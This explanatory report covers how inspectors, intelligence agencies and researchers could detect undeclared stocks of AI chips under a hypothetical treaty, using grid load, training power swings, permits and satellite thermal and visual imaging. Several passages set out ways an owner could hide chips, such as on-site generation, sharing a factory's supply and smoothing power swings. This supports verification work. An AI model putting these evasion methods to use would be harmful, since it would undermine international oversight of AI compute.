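# Energy, cooling and trade evidence for detecting hidden stocks of AI chips

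## What counts as a hidden chip reserve, and what it means to detect one

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design the large majority of them, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from the research institute Epoch AI. AI chips are convenient for an international agreement to limit because they are expensive and specialised, and developers of leading models need thousands of them. No such agreement is in force, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts one. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the single steps of the arithmetic) and concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. One H100-equivalent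 is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

A party to such an agreement would have reasons to keep some chips back. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that one-sided restraint could put a state at a strategic disadvantage, so a government that suspects its rivals of cheating may want a reserve as insurance. Another government may plan from the start to continue prohibited training. A company may only want to protect an investment. The motive makes little difference to the search, since the chips are the same in each case.

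### The reserve and its near relations

A hidden reserve consists of chips that a party holds but has not declared, whether they are running, in storage or in transit. Declared holdings are the chips it has reported under the agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) frames the problem similarly, with most existing chips entering the control regime when parties declare them at the outset and the search covering the rest. If inspectors then tracked every new chip from the factory onwards, the parties would need to search for hidden capacity only when they enter the agreement, because nothing could be added to the reserve afterwards.

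A hidden chip reserve is different from a secret data centre. The owner of a secret data centre may have declared every chip inside it while keeping the address classified. A reserve doesn't need a data centre, since the chips can sit in crates in a warehouse. This matters because much of the literature aims to find data centres. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) names unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training as the two violations worth detecting. Baker and colleagues also include large, decentralised collections of chips. A single warehouse of boxed chips fits neither description well.

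Smuggled chips are chips that crossed a border in breach of export law. Estimates of smuggling are a poor stand-in for estimates of hidden reserves, because a country could declare all the chips it obtained in breach of American law under a later treaty, or report only half of those it bought lawfully. In estimating smuggling, Epoch AI counts chips and servers that smugglers physically moved into China and leaves out computing that Chinese customers rent abroad, which American rules generally permit. Negotiators would have to decide whether the owner or the user declares rented chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns them to the cloud company.

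Of these, ordinary inventory is the hardest to tell from a hidden reserve, because chips wait for weeks or months between delivery and first use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives cumulative sales of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were operating if installation lagged sales by one quarter, and about 12 million if it lagged by two. On those assumptions, between 4 and 8 million H100-equivalents had been sold but were not yet operating, nearly all of them presumably for innocent reasons. If an agreement requires parties to declare chips on delivery, undeclared chips in storage violate it and count as part of a hidden reserve. If it requires them to declare only installed chips, the same chips are legal, and a party that wants a reserve can claim that its chips are awaiting installation.

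### What a chip leaves behind

A signature is an observable trace that is more likely if a hidden reserve exists than if it does not. The signatures an observer can hope to find depend on what is happening to the chips.

| State of the chip | Traces that arise | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| In transit | Invoices, payments, customs declarations, freight records | Power draw and waste heat |
| Stored | A lease, guards, staff who know what the crates contain | Power draw, waste heat and any need for cooling plant |
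| Running | Power draw, waste heat, cooling plant, network connections, operating staff | Little, unless the owner conceals it |

Power draw and waste heat are operating signatures because they exist only while chips run. Chillers and cooling towers are a borderline case because they stay visible when the chips are off, but they count as operating signatures since idle chips in storage don't need them. Sales, payments and customs records are acquisition signatures, which arise when somebody makes, buys or moves chips.

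Operating and acquisition signatures have different weaknesses. An operating signature shows that something at a particular address is drawing power now, but it disappears when the owner turns the equipment off. An acquisition signature remains even when a chip is sitting in a warehouse, because the chip still had to be bought and shipped, and a seller, a bank and two customs services may hold copies of the paperwork. However, this evidence can be years old, and it shows where a chip first went, which may not be where it is now.

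### From an odd reading to a finding

To fully detect a reserve, an observer has to notice an anomaly, identify it as AI chips, and establish who owns them and that the owner has not declared them. An observer can succeed at one step and still fail at the next. For example, an analyst with access to grid data might notice a large load that stays flat day and night. This is unusual because most commercial buildings use much less power at night, but Koopmanschap and Barten list cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, refrigerated buildings and continuous-process factories among the sites with the same flat profile. Even if an inspector finds racks of AI chips inside, their owner may have declared them.

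Acquisition evidence tends to show what the goods are and who bought them before it shows where they are. A sales ledger, for example, lists AI chips and their buyer but not where the chips are kept. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 78 percent of the world's stock of AI chips to an owning company but matched only 15 percent to particular facilities. The facility matching covered only large sites, so a fuller search would narrow the gap.

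A search's detection probability is the chance that it finds a reserve of a given size if one exists. Its false alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that it wrongly flags. False alarms come from look-alikes, which are innocent sites or transactions that produce the same signature as a reserve.

In a hypothetical country, one of 1,000 large, steady electricity loads feeds a hidden reserve. A search has a detection probability of 80 percent and a false alarm rate of 2 percent. On average, it flags 0.8 sites that hold the reserve and about 20 that don't (2 percent of 999), so the chance that any one flagged site holds the reserve is 0.8 divided by 20.8, or about 4 percent. Perfect detection would raise that chance only to about 5 percent, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent instead would raise it to 44 percent. The original search is still useful to inspectors with the right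 to visit 21 sites, who would find the reserve four times in five. Analysts without that right would have no good way to narrow the list.

In practice, the chance of detecting a data centre depends heavily on its size, so a detection probability means little unless the facility's size is given. Koopmanschap and Barten report results from a satellite-image classifier that Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres. It found every facility in its sample with a capacity above 10 megawatts (MW) and missed all four below that, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four misses are weak evidence for a general rule, and the result assumes that nobody had tried to disguise the buildings.

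A search for smaller facilities also has to rule out more look-alikes. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. At the same 2 percent false alarm rate, a search of those above 10 MW would wrongly flag between 7 and 27, and a search down to 0.1 MW would wrongly flag between 200 and 600, not counting factories or cold stores.

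### A reserve of 100,000 H100-equivalents

This report uses the example of a party that has hidden 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.5 percent of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025. That share has since fallen because sales have kept growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing capacity sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Half a percent of the world's supply is still a lot of computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 103,000 H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2023 and about 1.7 million two years later. The reserve would also reach the threshold of 10²⁴ operations in the draft by Scher and colleagues in about seven hours. If each H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 percent of its peak rate at 16-bit precision, 100,000 of them perform 4 × 10¹⁹ a second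 and reach the threshold in 25,000 seconds.

Epoch AI lists the H100 at $25,000 and 700 watts, so the chips in the reserve would cost $2.5 billion and draw 70 MW. The whole site would draw more, because servers, networking and cooling also use power. Koopmanschap and Barten use a figure of 10 MW per 10,000 H100-equivalents, which gives 100 MW. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a site draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, which gives about 140 MW.

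These figures assume that the reserve consists of H100s, but it could contain other chips. Epoch AI converts other chips to H100 equivalents by dividing their peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s, so about 43,000 of them would provide the same capacity. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export controls, counts as about 0.15, so the reserve would need about 670,000 of them. A reserve of H20s would therefore fill many more crates and, once running, draw far more power. The conversion is based on chip specifications, which can differ from real performance.

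How easy the reserve is to find depends on how its owner arranges it, and three arrangements cover most of the range.

The owner may put everything in one large site. Colossus 1, the data centre that Elon Musk's xAI built in Memphis, reached this size in September 2024, with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and was then the largest that Epoch AI had on record. The size of the largest recorded site has since doubled about every seven months, so a site that would once have stood out as the largest is now less conspicuous among bigger ones.

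The owner may instead split the chips among many small sites, for example 100 sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents each. Each site would draw about 1 MW and could use air-cooled chillers like those in hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. But the owner would need 100 leases and 100 sets of deliveries, and more people would know something about the chips.

The last arrangement is one unpowered warehouse. The chips do no work there and produce no operating signature. Their value lies in how the owner could use them later.

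Koopmanschap and Barten consider a 100,000-unit facility difficult to conceal. They also conclude that nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner works to conceal them. The running case is at the top of that range, where a search is most likely to succeed, so its results should not be applied to reserves a tenth of the size.

### Who can look

Researchers, journalists and other members of the public can use company filings, building permits, published trade data and commercial satellite images, some of which show details smaller than a metre. Epoch AI assembled its catalogue of large data centres from sources like these. Members of the public have no legal power to make a company answer questions or let them into its buildings.

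National intelligence agencies have the same material, plus informants, intercepted communications and better sensors. Wasil and colleagues use the arms-control term "national technical means" for methods a state can use without the suspect's permission. These methods include remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs analysis and financial intelligence.

Treaty inspectors depend on the consent of the suspected state, which accepts inspections when it joins the agreement but can obstruct them later. Only they have the right to enter a building and count the chips. Their strongest tool against a hidden reserve is the challenge inspection, a visit to a site that another party finds suspicious, whether or not the state has declared it. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and domestic police do most of the searching for hidden chips, with challenge inspections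 among their tools.

Researchers disagree about how much access some of these methods need. Koopmanschap and Barten say a state can carry out satellite surveillance alone, but that aircraft need access to the airspace and power monitoring needs the utility's cooperation. Wasil and colleagues say a state can also monitor energy use alone, because spies can obtain grid data. Both may be right about different cases, though stolen grid data will usually be less complete than a utility's own meter readings. Baker and colleagues give a smaller role to remote physical observation. They treat satellite images and open-source information as supplements, and rely mainly on whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work to find hidden chips.

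Detection also depends on who is hiding the chips. When a company conceals chips from its own government, that government can order the utility, the customs service and the banks to hand over their records, and a reserve of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have to go unnoticed when all three are compared. When the government owns the reserve, those institutions answer to the party under suspicion. A foreign observer then has to test their records as sceptically as the government's declaration, and the most valuable evidence is what the government cannot alter, such as heat seen from orbit or the seller's copy of an invoice.

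## Electricity use and grid connection requests

Running 100,000 H100s around the clock takes roughly as much electricity as 100,000 American homes use. Supplying that much power usually requires equipment that takes years to plan and build, so a large reserve of chips can leave evidence before it starts running as well as afterwards. The amount of evidence depends on the size of the load, which grows at each step between the chip and the electricity meter.

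### From the chip to the meter

The reserve's chips draw 70 MW, but the servers that hold them draw more. According to Nvidia's *HGX H100 PCF Summary*, a carbon-footprint document, the board that carries eight H100s typically draws 5.6 kilowatts (kW). The server also contains two ordinary processors, memory, storage, network cards and fans. Nvidia's specification for its eight-chip server, the DGX H100, gives a maximum power draw of 10.2 kW. The same page lists a heat output equivalent to 11.3 kW, but a server can't keep giving off more heat than the power it takes in, so the electrical figure is safer to use.

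The reserve fills 12,500 of these servers. They take up 3,125 racks at four servers per rack, the usual density in Nvidia's *Electrical Specifications*. They draw 127.5 MW at their rated maximum.

In practice, servers draw less than their rated power. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024), Latif, Newkirk and colleagues measured an eight-H100 server while it trained an image classifier and a language model. Its draw peaked at about 8.4 kW, 18 percent below the rating, even with the chips almost fully busy. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025) covers more training jobs at two facilities, and the highest average draw for any job was 7.79 kW per server.

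A site also needs power for cooling and to cover electrical losses. Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness, the site's total power divided by the power that reaches the computers. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) describes a Department of Energy study that assumed ratios of 1.1 and 1.2 for cryptocurrency mines. The same range is plausible for an efficient AI site.

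| Step | At the rated maximum | At the highest measured average |
|---|---|---|
| One eight-chip server | 10.2 kW | 7.79 kW |
| 12,500 servers | 127.5 MW | 97 MW |
| Whole site, overhead ratio 1.1 | 140 MW | 107 MW |
| Whole site, overhead ratio 1.2 | 153 MW | 117 MW |

Network switches and separate storage would add a little more. The two columns also correspond to different records. An owner who wants a grid connection would normally ask for enough to cover the maximum, so the application might be for 140 to 153 MW, while the meter would record 107 to 117 MW during training. An analyst who searches both kinds of record for a load of exactly 130 MW could miss the reserve in both.

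### How newer chips shrink the load

Newer chips do more computing per watt, so the same computing capacity needs less power each year. Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, illustrates this because Google has added similar buildings there at different dates. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that each building supports 79 MW of IT power, which covers the computers but not cooling. The last two columns below are derived from those estimates.

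| Building | Start of operation | H100-equivalents added | IT power per H100-equivalent | IT power for a reserve of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 1.98 kW | 198 MW |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 1.65 kW | 165 MW |
| 3 | June 2026 | 111,000 | 0.71 kW | 71 MW |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 304,000 | 0.26 kW | 26 MW |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 401,000 | 0.20 kW | 20 MW |

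Epoch AI estimates that the whole site now has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028. The reserve needs 119 MW of IT power at the current power per H100-equivalent, or 44 MW at the projected level. With an overhead ratio of 1.2, it would draw 143 MW or 52 MW at the meter.

The projections are much less certain than the present figures. In May 2026 the land for Buildings 4 and 5 was still empty, and Epoch AI inferred that Google would build there because Google had cleared the ground. But even under the site-wide projection, the reserve would fall below some of the thresholds at which grid operators give a load special attention. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the main Texas grid, has a separate approval process for large flexible loads above 75 MW. A reserve of chips like those in Building 3 would exceed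 that threshold, drawing about 85 MW with cooling, while a reserve of the chips expected in Building 5 would draw about 24 MW and could connect as an ordinary industrial customer.

Old chips don't become more efficient, however. A party that kept back H100s in 2024 still needs more than 100 MW to run them all in 2028. The smaller figures apply to a party that acquires its reserve later.

### What the load looks like

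Computing sites with loads of 100 MW or more used to be unusual. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) gives a range of 300 MW to 10 gigawatts (GW), or 10,000 MW, for AI training campuses, so the reserve would now be small compared with the largest declared sites.

The reserve's electricity use would also be too small to detect in national totals. *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024), by the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), puts average US demand at about 450,000 MW. The reserve would add 0.03 percent. The EIA's estimate for Bitcoin mining alone ranged from 25 to 91 terawatt-hours a year, a spread nearly 60 times the reserve's annual use. An analyst therefore has to examine individual grid connections.

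A flat load at a single grid connection could still come from many kinds of site, but synchronised training can produce a more distinctive pattern. Thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results, then start the next round. According to *EasyRider* (2026), an H100's power drops by 80 percent almost instantly when the exchange begins. If all the chips in the reserve worked on one job, their combined draw would repeatedly fall by about 56 MW and recover.

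Measurements at real sites support this account. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) presents load traces from large training runs in which the chips' demand rises and falls together. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites production clusters of H100 servers whose demand swings repeat at intervals from one second to a few tens of seconds. The swings can be visible on the grid outside the site. Cheerla (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, describes a year of high-speed measurements by Dominion, a utility in Virginia. They included a swing about every 2.5 seconds, which analysts first mistook for a grid stability problem and later traced to computing work.

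In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter on a site's power supply could detect training by this rhythm. The rhythm's frequency drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so a search for one fixed frequency loses it. They adapted a method from passive sonar that tracks the frequency as it changes. In five-minute simulations where the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs with a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

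Kimpson and colleagues tested a detector meant to distinguish AI training from inference (the running of finished models), using power traces generated by a mathematical model. The detector needed at least two meter readings a second. A billing meter that records average use every 15 or 30 minutes would miss the power swings entirely, so an inspector would have to install a suitable instrument at a site already under suspicion. The researchers acknowledge that other equipment with a similar power cycle would also trigger the detector.

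Operators may also remove the swings for innocent reasons. Southern Company, a utility in the American South, now limits a site's swings to 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles a second, according to Cheerla. The limit applies to narrow frequency bands, so it isn't directly comparable with the reserve's 56 MW, but a site on that scale would probably need smoothing equipment. *EasyRider* proposes batteries and filters in each rack, which spread the abrupt drop over tens of seconds. As more utilities adopt such limits, a smooth load will become weaker evidence that a site is not training.

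Grid faults can also reveal a large computing load. When the voltage dips, a data centre's protection equipment may switch it to batteries and then to backup generators, which removes its demand from the grid. On 22 July 2026, about 3,800 MW of demand dropped off this way after a single fault on the grid that serves much of the eastern United States. Cheerla reports that ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, has analysed 32 events of 100 MW or more since January 2023. If the whole reserve were in Texas and dropped off at once, it would meet that threshold. However, 28 of the 32 events involved cryptocurrency mines, so such a drop suggests a computing load but doesn't show what it is computing.

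### The trail before the power comes on

An interconnection request is an application to connect a large new electrical load or generator to the grid. The utility studies whether its lines and power stations can serve the site, and then it or the customer builds what is missing. A large data centre typically has one or more main transformers to lower the transmission voltage, smaller substations to distribute the power, and battery-backed supplies to protect the servers.

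These steps happen at very different times before a site starts operating. A new high-voltage line usually takes the longest, often five years or more in the United States, because its builder needs permits and land along the whole route. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and buyers in the mid-2020s have commonly waited two years or more. A site beside a line with spare capacity can connect much sooner. In Omaha, Google began clearing land in November 2021, more than two years before the first building opened. Epoch AI estimates that Building 3 took 20 months from foundation to operation, and that all its backup generators were in place about eight months before it started up.

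The application also describes the load. Grid operators increasingly require computer models of how a site will respond to faults, and applicants have to disclose something about the equipment inside to prepare one. Cheerla found no step in the operators' procedures that compares the submitted model with the finished site's measured response, so an applicant who described an AI site as something else might pass this part of the process.

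The public usually has to work from other documents. *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, by the energy project tracker Cleanview, explains that researchers cannot download a public list of data centres waiting for connection, although such lists exist for power stations. Cleanview found its sites mainly through state permits for backup diesel generators, company filings and local news. One Texas permit file contained 312 pages on OpenAI's Stargate project under the name Longhorn Data Center, and Meta had used a holding company called Wildcat LLC. Three people needed most of a summer to assemble the first version of the list. Epoch AI's power estimate for Omaha also drew partly on a draft air permit that describes the cooling towers.

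These cases show that a false or unfamiliar company name doesn't hide a project once somebody has a reason to read its permits. They are weaker evidence that permits would reveal a hidden reserve of chips, because these developers wanted privacy from competitors and neighbours but still told regulators what they were building. A company hiding chips from its own government would have to lie in the permit, while a government hiding its own chips could leave the documents unpublished.

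Applications also produce many false leads. According to the Congressional Research Service, large loads seeking connection to the ERCOT grid rose from 63 GW in 2024 to about 226 GW in December 2025, with data centres making up about 73 percent. The December total is half of average US demand, and Texas is very unlikely to build it all. Some developers apply before they have a customer or financing, and some file at several locations for one project and drop the slower ones. EIA earlier reported 41 GW of requests to ERCOT for cryptocurrency mines, of which only 9 GW had approved planning studies.

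A request for 150 MW would make up less than 0.1 percent of the total capacity requested in Texas, and most of the other requests would be equally hard to judge on paper. Equipment on the ground is better evidence, since few developers would pay for a substation on speculation. But the equipment appears later, which leaves inspectors less time to act.

### Smelters, chip factories and mines

Once a site is running, the main difficulty is telling it apart from other large, steady loads. Aluminium smelters are the easiest to rule out because, although they can draw hundreds of megawatts day and night, they also receive shiploads of alumina and send out metal. A chip factory looks more like a data centre because it has extensive cooling and few bulky deliveries. However, chip factories cost billions of dollars and depend on a small number of equipment suppliers, so analysts can usually list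 the genuine ones.

Cryptocurrency mines are the most serious look-alike because they are also buildings or containers full of computers, and many are about the right size. EIA had identified 137 mining sites in the United States by early 2024. It could establish maximum demand for only 101 of them, which totaled 10,275 MW. The average was about 102 MW per site, close to what the reserve would draw. EIA had both a location and a capacity for only 52 sites.

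No newer federal count exists. The EIA received emergency approval for a compulsory survey of cryptocurrency miners but withdrew the survey on 1 March 2024 after mining companies sued. By April 2026 it had not tried again, according to the Congressional Research Service, although it had announced three voluntary pilot studies of data centres. The United States therefore has no complete list of its own mines, the most troublesome look-alikes for AI sites, even though most of their owners had no reason to hide. An agreement that required parties to register mines would make hidden AI sites considerably easier to find.

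Cryptocurrency miners often shut down when electricity prices rise, and grid operators pay some of them to do so, whereas an AI company in the middle of a training run has more reason to keep going. Mining machines also test guesses independently, so their power use should not rise and fall together as it does in synchronised training.

The second difference could help inspectors. Suppose a search has narrowed the candidates to the 137 mines and one AI site posing as a mine. Choosing at random would find the AI site less than 1 percent of the time. If the error rates reported by Kimpson and colleagues held here, one five-minute observation of each site would flag the AI site with 96 percent probability, along with one or two mines on average. Each flagged site would then have about a 41 percent chance of being the AI site. Further observations would improve these odds, but the 1 percent false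 alarm rate comes from simulated inference and could be higher or lower for real mines.

### Power that never crosses a public meter

An owner can avoid the grid by generating electricity on site, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider a relatively straightforward way to defeat power monitoring at any scale. On-site generation removes the interconnection request and the utility's readings, but the generators leave other evidence. xAI used gas turbines at its first Memphis site to start operating before the grid could supply all the power it wanted. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American advocacy group, published aerial photographs of 35 turbines there, although xAI had applied for a permit covering only 15. A site with that many turbines also needs a large, continuous gas supply, normally by pipeline.

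Power stations that sell electricity to a neighboring computing site can show up in official statistics. The EIA examined five small American plants where cryptocurrency miners had set up operations. The plants' combined output rose sharply from 2021, and a growing share of it was used on site. The EIA could detect this because nearly every American power station has to report its generation to the agency. An unregistered station would be missing from the data, so analysts would have to find it from the air or by tracing its fuel.

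On-site generation may also become too common to attract suspicion. One bill before the US Congress would require data centres that use at least 50 MW to be able to generate all their own electricity, according to the Congressional Research Service. If many declared sites had turbines, turbines would be much weaker evidence of an undeclared one.

The reserve could instead share the supply of an existing factory. This avoids new lines and transformers, and the utility already expects the site to use a lot of electricity. A former aluminium smelter site in Rockdale, Texas, shows how well such locations suit computing. The operators of two cryptocurrency mines there estimate that each mine can require up to 500 MW. These mines operate openly, but an owner could in principle put chips beside a factory that is still working.

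Inspectors could then compare the factory's electricity use with its output. A smelter needs roughly 14 megawatt-hours to make a tonne of aluminium, so a 130 MW load uses as much electricity in a year as making about 80,000 tonnes. At a smelter that makes 250,000 tonnes a year, that would be about a third of output, and the managers would find it hard to explain. A 24 MW load of newer chips would equal only 6 percent of output, which they could attribute to old equipment or poor maintenance. The comparison requires honest production figures, and it works less well for a chip factory, where power use varies with the product.

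Foreign observers can't rely on any of these records if the hidden chips belong to the state that controls the utilities. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favour tracking chips and their supply chain over trying to detect secret data centres, partly because they expect them to be hard to find. Satellites can still photograph new substations and transmission lines, but the images show only that a large load is coming.

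Such a state may be unable to edit one electrical trace, because large power swings travel through a connected grid. In 2019, a faulty steam turbine in Florida produced a 200 MW oscillation. According to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters*, it reached New England at 50 MW and lasted 18 minutes. Instruments in one country might therefore detect a large training run in a neighbouring country on the same synchronised grid. But the reserve's 56 MW swing is much smaller than Florida's, and how far it would travel depends on whether its frequency matches a natural frequency of the grid. Observers would also have difficulty locating the source, and rack-level batteries could remove the swing before it left the building.

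## Waste heat and cooling equipment seen from above

A government that falsifies its utilities' records still can't stop 100,000 working chips from giving off heat. Satellites can measure the warmth with thermal infrared cameras, and ordinary satellite photographs show the machinery that carries the heat away, such as chillers and cooling towers. Infrared and visual surveillance provide different information, although Koopmanschap and Barten put them in a single category. Warmth is evidence that equipment was running when the satellite passed over, while the machinery indicates only how much heat the site could remove at full load.

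### From electricity to surface temperature

Nearly all the electricity that a data centre uses turns into heat. Computing does no mechanical work and stores almost no energy, so the current heats the circuits it passes through. The fans move air, but friction soon turns that energy into heat too. The reserve of 100,000 H100s, which would draw 107 to 117 MW during training, would therefore give off about 110 MW of heat.

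A satellite can't measure that total. Its thermal camera records the infrared radiation that surfaces emit, which increases as they warm up, and analysts convert this into a surface temperature. A good emitter radiates about 460 watts per square metre at 27°C and about 525 watts at 37°C. Cooling equipment with a surface of 500 square metres, 10 degrees warmer than its surroundings, would radiate an extra 32 kW, or 0.03 percent of the reserve's heat. Nearly all the rest would leave in moving air, which is almost transparent at the wavelengths these cameras use.

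Two sites with the same power draw can look quite different in thermal images. Large fans that move a lot of air keep the equipment's surfaces cooler than small fans do. Bare metal emits little infrared, so a hot steel duct can look cold.

Evaporative cooling weakens the signal further. A cooling tower evaporates some of its water, which absorbs a lot of heat without making the tower hot. On a summer afternoon, a wet tower at 30°C may appear as a cold spot beside a sunlit roof at 50°C. But removing 110 MW entirely by evaporation would use about 4,000 tonnes of water a day, since each kilogram absorbs about 2.4 megajoules as it evaporates. The towers would also send up visible plumes in cold weather.

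### What thermal satellites can resolve

A warm patch is easier to see when each pixel covers less ground. Landsat 8 and 9, two American government satellites whose images are free, have thermal pixels 100 metres across. The 500 square metres of equipment in the example would fill 5 percent of one such pixel and raise its average temperature by about 0.5 degrees. In an image with 3.5-metre pixels, the same equipment would fill about 40 pixels, most of which would show nearly the full 10-degree difference.

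The reserve could have more warm equipment than that. Koopmanschap and Barten give a typical air-cooled chiller a capacity of a few hundred tons of refrigeration. If each chiller had a capacity of 300 to 500 tons, or about 1 to 1.8 MW, the reserve would need roughly 80 to 130 of them to remove 140 MW at full load. If each were the size of a 12-metre shipping container, 100 of them would cover about 3,000 square metres. If they were 10 degrees warmer than their surroundings, they would raise the temperature of a single Landsat pixel by 3 degrees, or of four pixels by about 0.75 degrees each.

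Differences this small are hard to interpret in one image, because wet ground, shade and roofing materials can easily produce larger ones. Repeated images help, and the two Landsat satellites together pass over most places every eight days, or about 46 times a year. But thermal infrared doesn't penetrate thick cloud, and clouds cover about two-thirds of the Earth at any time, which leaves perhaps 15 clear images a year.

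Suppose the temperature difference between a site and its neighbours normally varies by 1 degree from one image to the next. Averaging 15 images reduces the error to about 0.26 degrees, so a 0.5-degree rise is nearly twice the error. A rise that large might strengthen an existing suspicion about one site, but about 26 out of 1,000 ordinary sites would show one by chance.

Night images remove one of the main sources of confusion, which is heat from the sun. Around midday in summer, the sun delivers about 1 kW to each square metre, so a 10-hectare site receives roughly 100 MW, nearly as much as the reserve gives off. Dark roofs and car parks absorb much of this heat and stay warm into the evening. Working machinery therefore stands out most clearly from its surroundings late on a cold, clear night. But Landsat usually takes its images in mid-morning and collects night images of land mainly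 on request.

The British company SatVu sells much sharper thermal images. The European Space Agency's *Announcement of Opportunity for HotSat-1* says SatVu's first satellite could take images day and night at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. It operated only from June to December 2023. HotSat-2 followed on 30 March 2026. The World Meteorological Organization lists it as operational, in an orbit that crosses the equator northbound at noon local time, so its southbound passes fall near midnight.

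HotSat-2 detects mid-wave infrared (about 3.7 to 5 micrometres), according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* by Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026). Sensors that measure exact sea temperatures compare two longer wavelengths, near 11 and 12 micrometres, to correct for water vapour in the air. An analyst checking only whether one chiller is warmer than the one beside it doesn't need this correction. But reflected sunlight is fairly strong in the mid-wave band, which is another reason to prefer the midnight pass.

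A camera this sharp is better for checking a suspected site than for finding one. Each SatVu image covers 16 square kilometres, so photographing a country the size of France once would take about 34,000 images. SatVu plans a fleet of eight satellites, which should be able to measure any building several times a day, according to eoPortal, a directory of Earth-observation missions.

### How well thermal images work on real data centres

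SatVu told investors in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) that its satellites could detect a data centre starting up, often days or weeks before any public announcement, and could keep watch regardless of weather. When it published this in January 2026, HotSat-1 had been out of service for two years and HotSat-2 had not yet launched. Cloud would also interrupt the monitoring. Detecting a start-up this way is plausible, since chillers warm up when a site starts, but SatVu gave no figures for start-ups missed or wrongly reported.

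SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of one large computing site, a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The company described it as showing activity in near real time, although the dates of its satellites suggest that the image was about two years old. The image is still useful because, with 3.5-metre pixels, SatVu could pick out which substation units and cooling equipment were under load. Bitcoin machines and AI chips warm their chillers in the same way, so an analyst could use such an image to tell whether a site is busy or idle, but not what its computers are doing.

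There is little independent evidence. The best-known study is a working paper by a team led from the University of Cambridge, whose findings Fortune (2026) reported as a "data heat island effect". The study used NASA land surface temperature records from 2004 to 2024 and found an average rise of about 2°C around more than 6,000 data centres. If waste heat caused a rise of that size, even coarse satellite data could help locate hidden sites.

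The Uptime Institute, which advises the data-centre industry, argues that concrete roofs and car parks alone could account for the increase in land surface temperature. The blogger Andy Masley similarly objects that land surface temperature is the temperature of whatever surface the satellite observes, including a roof, and can differ greatly from air temperature. The objection is sound, although Uptime's members have an interest in the answer. Building even an empty warehouse on a field makes the site hotter in satellite data.

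A better test would compare the same building before and after its computers start running. The roof and car park would appear in both sets of images, so a further rise in temperature at start-up would be good evidence of waste heat. Researchers could use a nearby warehouse of the same age as a control. No peer-reviewed study appears to have done this for a large sample of data centres.

Research on ordinary buildings suggests looking when the ground is cold. *Estimating building energy efficiency from street view imagery* (2022) used Landsat 8 data to estimate how much heat buildings lose. The researchers kept only observations in which the ground was colder than 5°C, a limit they chose after consulting thermal-imaging specialists. Their data had 30-metre pixels, but these were resampled from coarser originals, so they add no detail about a small row of chillers.

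Aircraft and drones can observe a site from closer range. Epoch AI's researchers sometimes use thermal video from drones to establish whether a data centre is operating and what cooling equipment it has, according to its *Methodology*. They can do this because they fly in countries that allow it.

### Estimating power from chillers and fans

Ordinary satellite images provide firmer evidence than thermal ones, mainly because they are much sharper. To distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory, Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation. It prefers images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less, which are sharp enough to count the fans on each cooling unit.

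The count feeds a statistical model that Epoch AI built from the specifications of several hundred cooling products. The model estimates each unit's capacity from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and its floor area. Epoch AI then calculates the site's power in two steps:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total site power = IT power × peak power usage effectiveness

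The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI normally sets peak power usage effectiveness, the overhead ratio at full capacity, at 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and at 1.4 for others.

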